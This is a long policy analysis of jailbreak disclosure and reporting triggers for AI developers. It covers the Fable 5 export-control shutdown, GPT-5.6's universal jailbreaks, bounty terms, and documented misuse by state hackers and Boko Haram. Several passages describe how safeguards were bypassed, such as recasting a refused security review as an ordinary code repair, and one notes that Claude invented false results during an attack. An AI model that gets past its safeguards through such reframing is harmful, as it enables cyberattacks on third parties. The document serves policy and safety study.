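Four private testing organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June, and OpenAI says it had mitigated everything they found before the launch on 9 July. If so, no fix took more than 36 days, and some may have taken hours. But OpenAI had not yet released the model publicly, and the testers could immediately try each change. Fixing a flaw in a widely used model might take longer, because the developer would also have to avoid disrupting customers, or it might take less time, because the danger would be more urgent.

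OpenAI writes more cautiously about the UK AISI findings. It says it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" those jailbreaks by launch, which leaves open whether they had all stopped working.

For GPT-5.5, the time to an effective fix is unknown. OpenAI made several changes after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, but the institute could not check the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the verified severe cyber jailbreaks from a separate set of outside tests. But without a retest of the institute's jailbreak, it is unclear whether OpenAI's last change fixed it.

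Assessing a report can take weeks. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government and other partners for about two weeks to review a report from Amazon researchers. They were still examining how serious the finding was, so a deadline that started only when they agreed on its severity would have started late.

### How do developers learn of jailbreaks?

Developers find some jailbreaks themselves. Anthropic has an automated attacker, built on one of its own models, that repeatedly tries to make a protected model carry out short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. OpenAI says it will run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 continuously while people are using the model. A company that tests this way has a record of when each attack succeeded, so a discovery date should be relatively easy to establish.

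Hired testers and government institutes also work directly with the developer's staff, so their results reach people who understand them, usually with enough detail to reproduce the problem.

Bounty programs attract a wider range of testers but usually impose strict terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete process for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies require researchers to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before reporting jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need the company's consent to discuss a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed.

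Secrecy serves a good purpose while a dangerous method still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to how much it covers and how long it lasts. Secrecy agreements do not clearly let a researcher warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness, and they can prevent the researcher from telling a government. They may also deter some skilled people from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one person who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought a secrecy agreement was "a lot to ask".

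Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement and can tell other affected developers about it. They can also publish it after arranging the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would both benefit from better terms for outside researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But much of their evidence is about companies' published rules, which anyone can check.

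*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. About 64% had some channel for reporting security flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognised flaws specific to AI. A researcher may therefore find a reporting channel but not know whether the company accepts reports of jailbreaks.

### What happens to reports from outsiders?

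Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. They tried Google's alternative, the feedback buttons in its product. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no receipt and cannot explain the method that produced it. Google might therefore receive a complaint about one bad answer without learning that the same method worked on hundreds of other requests.

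SpaceXAI asks people to email problems with its models to a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used the address to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Staff may have investigated and fixed the flaw without replying to him, but an outsider cannot tell whether they did or whether nobody opened his report.

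Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence. A company's acknowledgement of a serious flaw could help someone who is later harmed prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that this fear explains any particular case. A reporting duty that begins at discovery could strengthen the incentive to stay silent, because a company that avoided confirming a flaw might also avoid the duty to report it.

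### When has a developer "discovered" a jailbreak?

For the October 2025 report, a legal duty to report could begin when the email arrived, when an employee first read it, when staff reproduced the jailbreak, or when they agreed that it was universal. The automated reply establishes only the first date. If the duty began at confirmation, a slow investigation would delay it, as can happen under the Cyber Resilience Act. If it began whenever an email arrived, companies would have deadlines for rumours and mistakes as well as real flaws.

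Some reported jailbreaks are false alarms. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed one researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that the model had not produced some of the published answers, and that the rest contained only general information already public. If Anthropic was right, there was no serious flaw to discover. But the company was judging a claim about its own product, and admitting a universal jailbreak would have damaged its reputation.

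The same problem can arise with hired testers. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its policy allowed the help the model gave in each case. A regulator would count 11 possible jailbreaks if it relied on the testers' initial reports, but no confirmed ones if it relied on Anthropic's classification.

A jailbreak may also become more serious as testers develop it. Within a few hours, UK AISI got Fable 5 to answer single questions, but it needed about two more days to make the model carry out several steps of an attack, and even then succeeded only sometimes. Davies reserves the term "universal" for methods that support harmful processes requiring many exchanges with a model. By that standard, the first success was not yet a universal jailbreak, and it is hard to say exactly when it would have become one.

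Sometimes a developer acts on a problem without accepting that it is a vulnerability. *Policy Pulse* describes a flaw that the security company Wiz reported in six AI coding assistants. A malicious project could trick users into approving changes to files outside the project. Amazon and Cursor fixed their products and registered the flaw as a vulnerability. Anthropic disputed that label, although it had added a related warning to its product nine days before Wiz's report. A regulator could date Anthropic's knowledge to the warning or to the report, while the company could argue that the flaw was not a vulnerability.

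Secrecy agreements make such disputes harder to settle. If a researcher cannot tell an authority when the company received a report, the authority may have only the company's account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. They see an early version in FLARE-AI, a reporting form designed by Longpre and colleagues that can pass reports to CERT/CC. Such an organisation could date each report independently of the developer, although its staff would still need time to check whether the jailbreak was real.

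## Can anyone tell when a jailbreak has been exploited?

The developer of a hosted AI model can often see misuse in more detail than a software maker can, but it may not know who the user is or what they intend. The publisher of an open-weight model sees almost nothing of how people use it. A reporting duty that begins at exploitation would therefore work best for large attacks carried out with a hosted model's help, and worst when someone gets a few dangerous answers and uses them offline.

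### Who can see an attack?

Router manufacturers rarely see attacks on their customers' devices, which is one reason lists of exploited software flaws miss so many. The developer of a hosted model is better placed to see attacks, because every request and answer passes through its servers.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of misuse from its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Its staff cannot read every conversation, so alongside its classifiers it uses software that summarises large numbers of conversations and looks for patterns.

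A developer can find things in its logs that governments would struggle to find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. In the past, governments and United Nations panels had to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public records.

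Misuse is hardest to detect in open-weight models, which are also the easiest to misuse once their safety controls are removed. The developer has no logs, even when people rent a copy from a hosting company, although that company may have some. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremists' use of technology, tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026) reports that about a third of the answers would have been of practical use to an attacker, and that open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request.

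A hosted provider can't monitor a tool built with its model if the tool doesn't run on that model, as a case in Mali shows. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which interrupted the design work but had no effect on the platform.

### What do hosted providers miss?

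Some businesses use AI models under zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. But if the provider later learns of a new jailbreak, it cannot search those conversations to see who has used it. The same problem arises when a provider deletes its logs after a fixed period.

In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform used a zero-retention service, which hid the content of the conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days, and its customers kept using Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer its most capable biology models safely.

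Resold access makes it harder to know who is behind an account. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Criminals also steal the digital keys that businesses use to connect to a model, which makes the criminals' requests appear to come from those businesses. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys.

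Even users may not know which model they are using. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. If one of those customers later told the police that Claude had helped with a crime, the customer would be honestly mistaken.

A single provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The virologists' platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The competitor would have seen those requests but might not have known that Claude would have refused them.

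Detection often depends on the safeguards that a jailbreak is designed to defeat, and this is its most serious limit. Anthropic discovered the virology platform because its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and staff then investigated where the request had come from. A jailbreak that got past the classifier would not have prompted that investigation. In one Chinese surveillance operation that Anthropic later uncovered, Claude had complied over many sessions without any intervention.

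The scale of an attack can reveal it even when the classifiers fail. Hackers who use a model to attack dozens of companies may send thousands of requests, sometimes several per second. Somebody who needs ten answers about a pathogen leaves a much smaller trace.

This makes it hard to interpret the absence of known misuse. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it was an attempt to train another model on their answers. The stronger safeguards on these models may have kept attackers out, or some misuse may have escaped both the safeguards and the monitoring. Fable 5 was also available for only part of the period the report covers.

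### How can a developer recognise a malicious actor?

People reading the logs often cannot tell why a user wanted forbidden help, because a safety researcher, a curious teenager and a would-be attacker may send the same words.

Anthropic's five biology cases show that even thousands of messages may not be enough to tell whether a jailbreak has been exploited. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. The researcher concealed their identity and location, which is suspicious, but people in countries that Anthropic does not serve have a reason to do this even if their work is harmless. Anthropic describes the people in all five cases as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm.

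Some scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A developer that read every message from one of these researchers would find no malicious intent, even though the programme was building weapons.

Openly stated malice is easier to recognise, but Anthropic considers it a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. A law that required evidence of malice would therefore tend to catch careless attackers before careful ones.

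The best evidence of who a user is often comes from outside the conversation. OpenAI (2025) linked a group of accounts used to develop malware to Russian-speaking criminals because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such criminals. OpenAI (2025) connected another case to Chinese intelligence interests. The activity overlapped with that of hacking groups two security firms had already described, and someone had reportedly used the email address behind one of the accounts to send phishing messages. Without such clues, a developer might have seen only a programmer asking for help with code.

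A person can also be both a researcher and a criminal. One hacker suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. A developer who checked whether this person was a genuine bounty hunter would have found that they were.

An authority would struggle to check the developer's conclusions. Bieringer and colleagues point out that companies usually keep their models and data confidential, which makes an AI vulnerability hard to share or reproduce without disclosing them. Outsiders can confirm a software flaw more easily because they can inspect the affected program. With a hosted model, the authority would have to rely on the developer's account of both the flaw and the user, unless it could demand access to the logs.

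### Is obtaining a dangerous answer enough?

When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the misuse and the harm happen together. But if a model explains how to make a weapon, the law could treat the jailbreak as exploited either when the user gets the explanation or when they act on it.

The treatment of ordinary software suggests that a malicious user has exploited a jailbreak once the model provides the forbidden help. An intruder who steals a list of passwords, for example, has exploited a flaw even if they never use the passwords. A report at this point is also more useful to the authorities, who might still be able to prevent an attack. If the law waited until the user acted on the answer, an exploitation trigger would differ little from the rules that already require a report after serious harm.

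One objection to counting a forbidden answer as exploitation is that the answer may be useless or freely available. Google defended its Gemini chatbot partly on these grounds in March 2026, after a study tested whether chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. In The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the researchers had tested an older model. Google said the current model had responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts and had given nothing "actionable" beyond what libraries and the open web offer. If obtaining such an answer did count as exploitation, the law would need a minimum level of severity, which the Cyber Resilience Act lacks.

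Waiting to report a jailbreak until a user acts on it could mean waiting a long time. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI banned an account linked to the attacker in a Canadian mass shooting eight months before the attack. The family of a gravely injured girl is suing the company for not telling the police about the attacker's troubling activity on ChatGPT. The ban does not show that the chatbot helped with the shooting or that the user got past its safeguards, and a court has yet to decide whether OpenAI should have warned anyone. But if a user did get dangerous help from a jailbroken model, a similar delay would leave the authorities uninformed for most of the time they had to intervene.

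The developer would also rarely learn what happened offline. The rocket builders in Yemen were unusual because they came back to discuss their failed test. Someone whose weapon worked would have less reason to return.

### What misuse is documented?

Developers have published the most detailed accounts of misuse. They can read the logs, but they choose which cases to describe and seldom give exact dates. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Evidence about terrorists comes mainly from interviews, court records and press reports.

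| Case | How it came to light | How long it had run | Did users get past safeguards? | When authorities heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage | Sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection in mid-September 2025 | Not stated | Yes | During the ten-day investigation |
| Rocket and missile software in Yemen | Anthropic's internal investigation | Not stated | Yes, for some requests | Date not stated |
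| Suspected ShinyHunters extortion | Anthropic detected the accounts | About three weeks on one stolen key, total not stated | Not stated | Date not stated |
| Platform for virologists | Anthropic's classifier blocked a request | Not stated | Not on the requests that prompted the investigation | May 2026, after the investigation |
| Boko Haram in Nigeria | A researcher interviewed former members | From 2023 or 2024 to at least mid-2025 | Yes, according to former members | Not stated, but the study became public in July 2026 |

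Anthropic's logs directly document the activity in the first four cases, but the company inferred who was behind it. In the virology case, the activity is well documented but malicious intent is not. The Boko Haram case is based on testimony.

#### State-linked and criminal hacking

The espionage campaign is the clearest documented case of attackers getting past a model's safeguards to do serious harm. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

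Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The attackers' method of overcoming Claude's refusals worked for finding weaknesses, breaking in and stealing data, so it looks more like a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks than a narrow one. Anthropic did not classify it that way, however.

Claude also hindered the attackers by sometimes inventing results, such as login details that did not work, so they had to check what it told them. Anthropic could see how the attackers had used Claude, but not what they might have done with other models. Anthropic also gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long it had gone unnoticed.

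In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described cases of ordinary criminals using AI, including a romance-scam bot and an online shop for stolen payment cards. In 2026, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude to break into companies and steal data for extortion. One of their attacks took hours from first access to bulk theft. Even if Anthropic had detected that attack immediately, a report within 24 hours could have arrived after the criminals had taken the data. The report might still have helped protect their next victims.

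Many of these cases are evidence of misuse but not of a jailbreak. Iranian security units, for example, asked Claude to profile people and to write surveillance software. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling, but the safeguards let many of the software requests through. Two of the biology cases involved research on venoms and toxins that Anthropic had designed its classifier not to block. Users don't need a jailbreak to get answers that a model was never meant to refuse. A law triggered by the exploitation of flaws might therefore not cover some serious misuse.

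#### Terrorist and other violent attacks

The best evidence on an organised extremist group comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings. Former members of both main factions said that outside jihadist contacts had trained selected people to use AI. One faction received repeated in-person sessions between 2023 and 2025, including instruction in jailbreaking. Interviewees described using AI to improve explosives, repair weapons and plan attacks.

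*Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the group used AI throughout 2024 and as recently as mid-2025. Members of rival factions, interviewed separately, named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools. The separate interviews make the general account more credible, but they cannot confirm what a particular model answered on a particular day. Some of the requests were also for general information that a chatbot might give anyone.

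Juelich's interviews are good evidence that terrorists sought and obtained help from AI, and that they treated refusals as a manageable obstacle. They are weaker evidence of how much difference the help made, because she does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities. She does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible, and she did not test whether the same methods would defeat the latest safeguards.

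Wider counts need similar caution. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which people used AI to help with a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). The link does not mean that AI caused the deaths, and an attacker who used a chatbot may not have needed a jailbreak.

A school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 illustrates the difference. SOFX reports that, according to Finnish court records, the 16-year-old attacker had used ChatGPT to research a stabbing, and DW adds that the attacker wrote a manifesto with its help. Neither documented use shows that the attacker bypassed a safeguard, since a chatbot may answer a question about anatomy or help to edit an essay without detecting the purpose of the request.

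CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* is sceptical of many claims about terrorists and AI, which it says often rest on worst-case speculation instead of demonstrated use. The Boko Haram interviews partly answer that criticism because they describe what members say they did. But CSIS also expects AI's effects on terrorism to be cumulative rather than revolutionary, and the interviews don't rule that out.

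### On which day would the clock have started?

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty did not exist when the espionage campaign took place, and it may not cover jailbreaks. But suppose a law for hosted models used the Act's test, which is reasonable certainty that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw.

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for ten days. If detection was on 15 September, the reporting clock would have started between then and the end of the investigation on 25 September. An unusual burst of hacking activity alone would not have been enough to start it, because companies hire people to test their defences. Anthropic would first have had to establish that the targets had not agreed to a test.

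The duty to report would most plausibly have begun within the first few days, because Anthropic would not have needed to identify the attackers' government or find every victim first. If it had become reasonably certain on 17 September, its early warning would have been due on 18 September. Anthropic contacted the authorities during the ten days without such a duty, so a legal requirement might have brought the first warning forward by only a few days. It published its report in November.

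For Boko Haram, the earliest date a developer became aware may be 10 July 2026, when Cambridge published the study, unless a developer named in it had already discovered the group's accounts or heard about them privately. The European Commission accepts published research as a possible source of reliable evidence, so a developer that found the interviews convincing might have become aware that day or soon afterwards. That would be about a year after the latest reported use and at least two years after the first training sessions may have taken place.

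A more cautious developer could argue that the interviews did not identify a specific flaw in its model. It would then search its records for the accounts. If it had deleted the conversations, or if the group had used resold access, the search might find nothing. The developer could remain uncertain indefinitely, and the reporting period would never start.

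## What happened when the US government acted on a jailbreak that researchers had found?

Testers may find a jailbreak within days of a model's release, but its misuse can go unnoticed for months. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, after Amazon researchers got past some of its safeguards. The controls led Anthropic to take the model offline, although nobody had reported any misuse. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

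### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers documented a way to extract information that could help a cyberattacker, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why it decided to test the safeguards.

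The government found out on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned what his researchers had found during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Herrera and Nolan got this account from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

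On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and gave it 90 minutes. Accounts conflict about the calls that followed. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says the company did not take the request seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic says that the first call contained no details of the problem and that the company never refused to fix anything.

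The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. American export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

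### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials defended the decision partly by saying their source was a "highly credible trusted partner", as quoted by CNAS. They also described a very serious flaw. According to Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5's users the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. It said the government had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. The technique had identified a few minor software flaws that were already public, and other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also understood that the government had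 received only one potential jailbreak, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about six companies.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account, but almost all of it comes from Anthropic or from a reviewer the company chose.

Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the statement of 12 June did not mention. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write an equivalent demonstration.

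If those results are right, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. The results are weaker evidence of what the technique might have done with harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but does not describe trying it on flaws that only Mythos could find, which would have been a better test of the officials' claim.

The main outside review of the research paper came from Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic had sent it to her and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers had given Fable 5 programs with known or planted flaws. It refused to review them for security problems, but complied when the researchers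 presented the work as an ordinary repair. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris concluded that this was everyday defensive work and not a bypass.

Her review is useful but limited, because she assessed a paper and does not describe repeating the experiments. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse. An independent review is unlikely to settle a dispute if one side distrusts the reviewer.

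About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding flaws and that defenders needed such tools. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read the paper, so their letter is better evidence about AI models' general abilities than about this jailbreak.

Specialists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. By Anthropic's summary, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment concerns the safeguards as a whole, not the severity of Amazon's finding.

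### Was the jailbreak the only reason?

The White House probably did not act only because of the Fable 5 jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would not explain that suspicion.

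There had also been a dispute about who could use Mythos. According to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having Chinese ties. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

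Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes unless autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance were excluded. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a supply chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports restricting AI exports in some circumstances, told CyberScoop in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

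Because the government's action had so many possible causes, this case doesn't show how it would treat a similar jailbreak at a company it trusted, or that news of a narrow jailbreak is enough to provoke a shutdown. The government may have acted mainly because of the jailbreak, or the jailbreak may have given officials an opportunity to do something they already wanted to do.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The order relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly those that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy of the model.

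### How did access return?

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks ended two days later without an agreement. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a limited group, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, more than 18 days after it went offline.

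Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Officials had earlier insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic did not provide such safeguards, and many experts doubt that anyone can.

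Anthropic provided a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model less useful to defenders, and the extra blocking partly supports her prediction.

Anthropic announced four commitments along with the return, without saying whether the government had made any of them a condition:

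- It will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The second commitment resembles a discovery trigger because it does not depend on malicious use. But it is voluntary and sets no deadline in hours or days. It also covers only significant jailbreaks. The company described Amazon's finding as minor, so the commitment might not have covered the jailbreak that led to it.

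Nobody can say whether the shutdown prevented any attacks, because criminals might not have used the technique even if Fable 5 had stayed online. If Anthropic's tests are right, they could have got the same help from other models during the shutdown. The shutdown did hurt defenders, who lost access to both models, although Anthropic's older ones remained available.

### Why did GPT-5.6 launch despite universal jailbreaks?

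A few weeks later, the government treated another finding very differently. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks that let the model carry out long hacking tasks. They appeared "at least as severe" as the jailbreak that led to the controls on Fable 5, according to Kahn's *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (2026).

The US government had intervened in this release too, but before the public had access. At its request, OpenAI began on 26 June with a preview for about 20 government-approved organisations. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the delay was meant to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. The White House cleared a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become normal.

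| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Researchers at Amazon, an investor in the developer | UK AISI, with privileged access |
| When | After public release | Before public release |
| How the US government heard | Amazon's chief executive told officials by phone | Unclear |
| What the developer had to work with | A research paper, and verbal evidence from the government | Jailbreaks found by testers working with its staff |
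| How broad it was | Disputed | Universal for cyberattacks |
| What happened to public access | Lost for more than 18 days | Began 13 days after the limited preview |

The timing justifies some of the difference. Fable 5 was already in public use when officials learned of the jailbreak, and they believed Anthropic was slow to respond. OpenAI had time to work on UK AISI's findings before it launched GPT-5.6. OpenAI also argues in its system card that the model is better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access should help defenders strengthen their systems first.

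But UK AISI still expected to find similar jailbreaks, and Anthropic had unsuccessfully made much the same argument about the benefits to defenders. It is also unclear whether the White House knew about the British findings when it cleared the release. If it did not, we can learn little from the two decisions about how officials weigh severity, because the officials may have had the relevant evidence in only one case.

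*Policy Pulse* notes that the executive branch settled both cases at its own discretion, without applying a statute or inviting public comment. Even if each decision was defensible, a developer could not have used the first to predict the second.

Whether a reporting duty would have applied in these two cases depends on how its trigger is worded. A duty triggered by exploitation would have covered neither, since there was no evidence of malicious use. A duty to report universal jailbreaks at discovery would have covered the GPT-5.6 findings, provided it applied before release or the jailbreaks still worked afterwards. If Anthropic's description was correct, that duty would not have covered Amazon's finding, which was the one that led the government to act.

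UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 also depended on OpenAI giving it access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. Without that access, governments would depend more on what developers and private researchers chose to tell them.

### Would a duty to report have helped?

Amazon warned senior officials about the jailbreak within two days of Fable 5's release, before anyone had reported an attack. A duty to report that began only at exploitation would have produced no report. But the officials had no agreed way to judge the warning. No rule specified how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify action, what evidence the government needed, or who should check it. The order came a day after Jassy's calls, and the review of Amazon's report took about two weeks more.

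Opponents of early reporting see this case as a warning about how governments act on unverified findings. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. Developers and their partners might also become less willing to share findings. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic.

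The same facts can support a formal duty to report. The government acted on a conversation between a chief executive and a cabinet member, neither of whom had done the tests. Under a reporting law, Anthropic would have had to send a written account to an office with technical staff. A useful report would have included the method, a comparison with other models' results and whether anyone else had used the technique. Anthropic was in a good position to check for other uses because it keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days.

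Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that outside pressure improves reporting. They attribute the relative openness of Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, which it created after the shutdown, to government pressure rather than to the severity of the risks.

Even with a duty to report, the more detailed report might have come too late. Suppose Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak on the morning of 10 June, and a law applied the Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines from then. Anthropic would have had to send a short warning by the morning of 11 June, before or around the time of Jassy's calls. The fuller notification, with an initial assessment, would not have been due until the morning of 13 June, when the models were already offline. That notification would have helped only if officials had been willing to wait for it.

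Officials would also have had to believe Anthropic. The company would presumably have called the jailbreak minor, as it did in public, and officials who distrusted it might have dismissed that assessment. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and assess the risk before the government chooses a response. The government needed no new reporting law to ask its own specialists to do this in June, because Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak.

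## Do the reasons for waiting until exploitation hold for AI models?

The reasons for waiting until exploitation are weaker for AI models than for ordinary software, but some still hold. Authorities could handle the likely number of reports about universal jailbreaks, and developers can measure much of a jailbreak's danger before a criminal uses it. Leaks would still be a serious risk, though, and it is often unclear what an authority could do with an early report.

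### Would authorities receive too many reports?

The large number of software flaws is a reason not to report each one at discovery. Universal jailbreaks are much rarer, and each leading developer would probably report only a few a year if one report covered all variants of a method.

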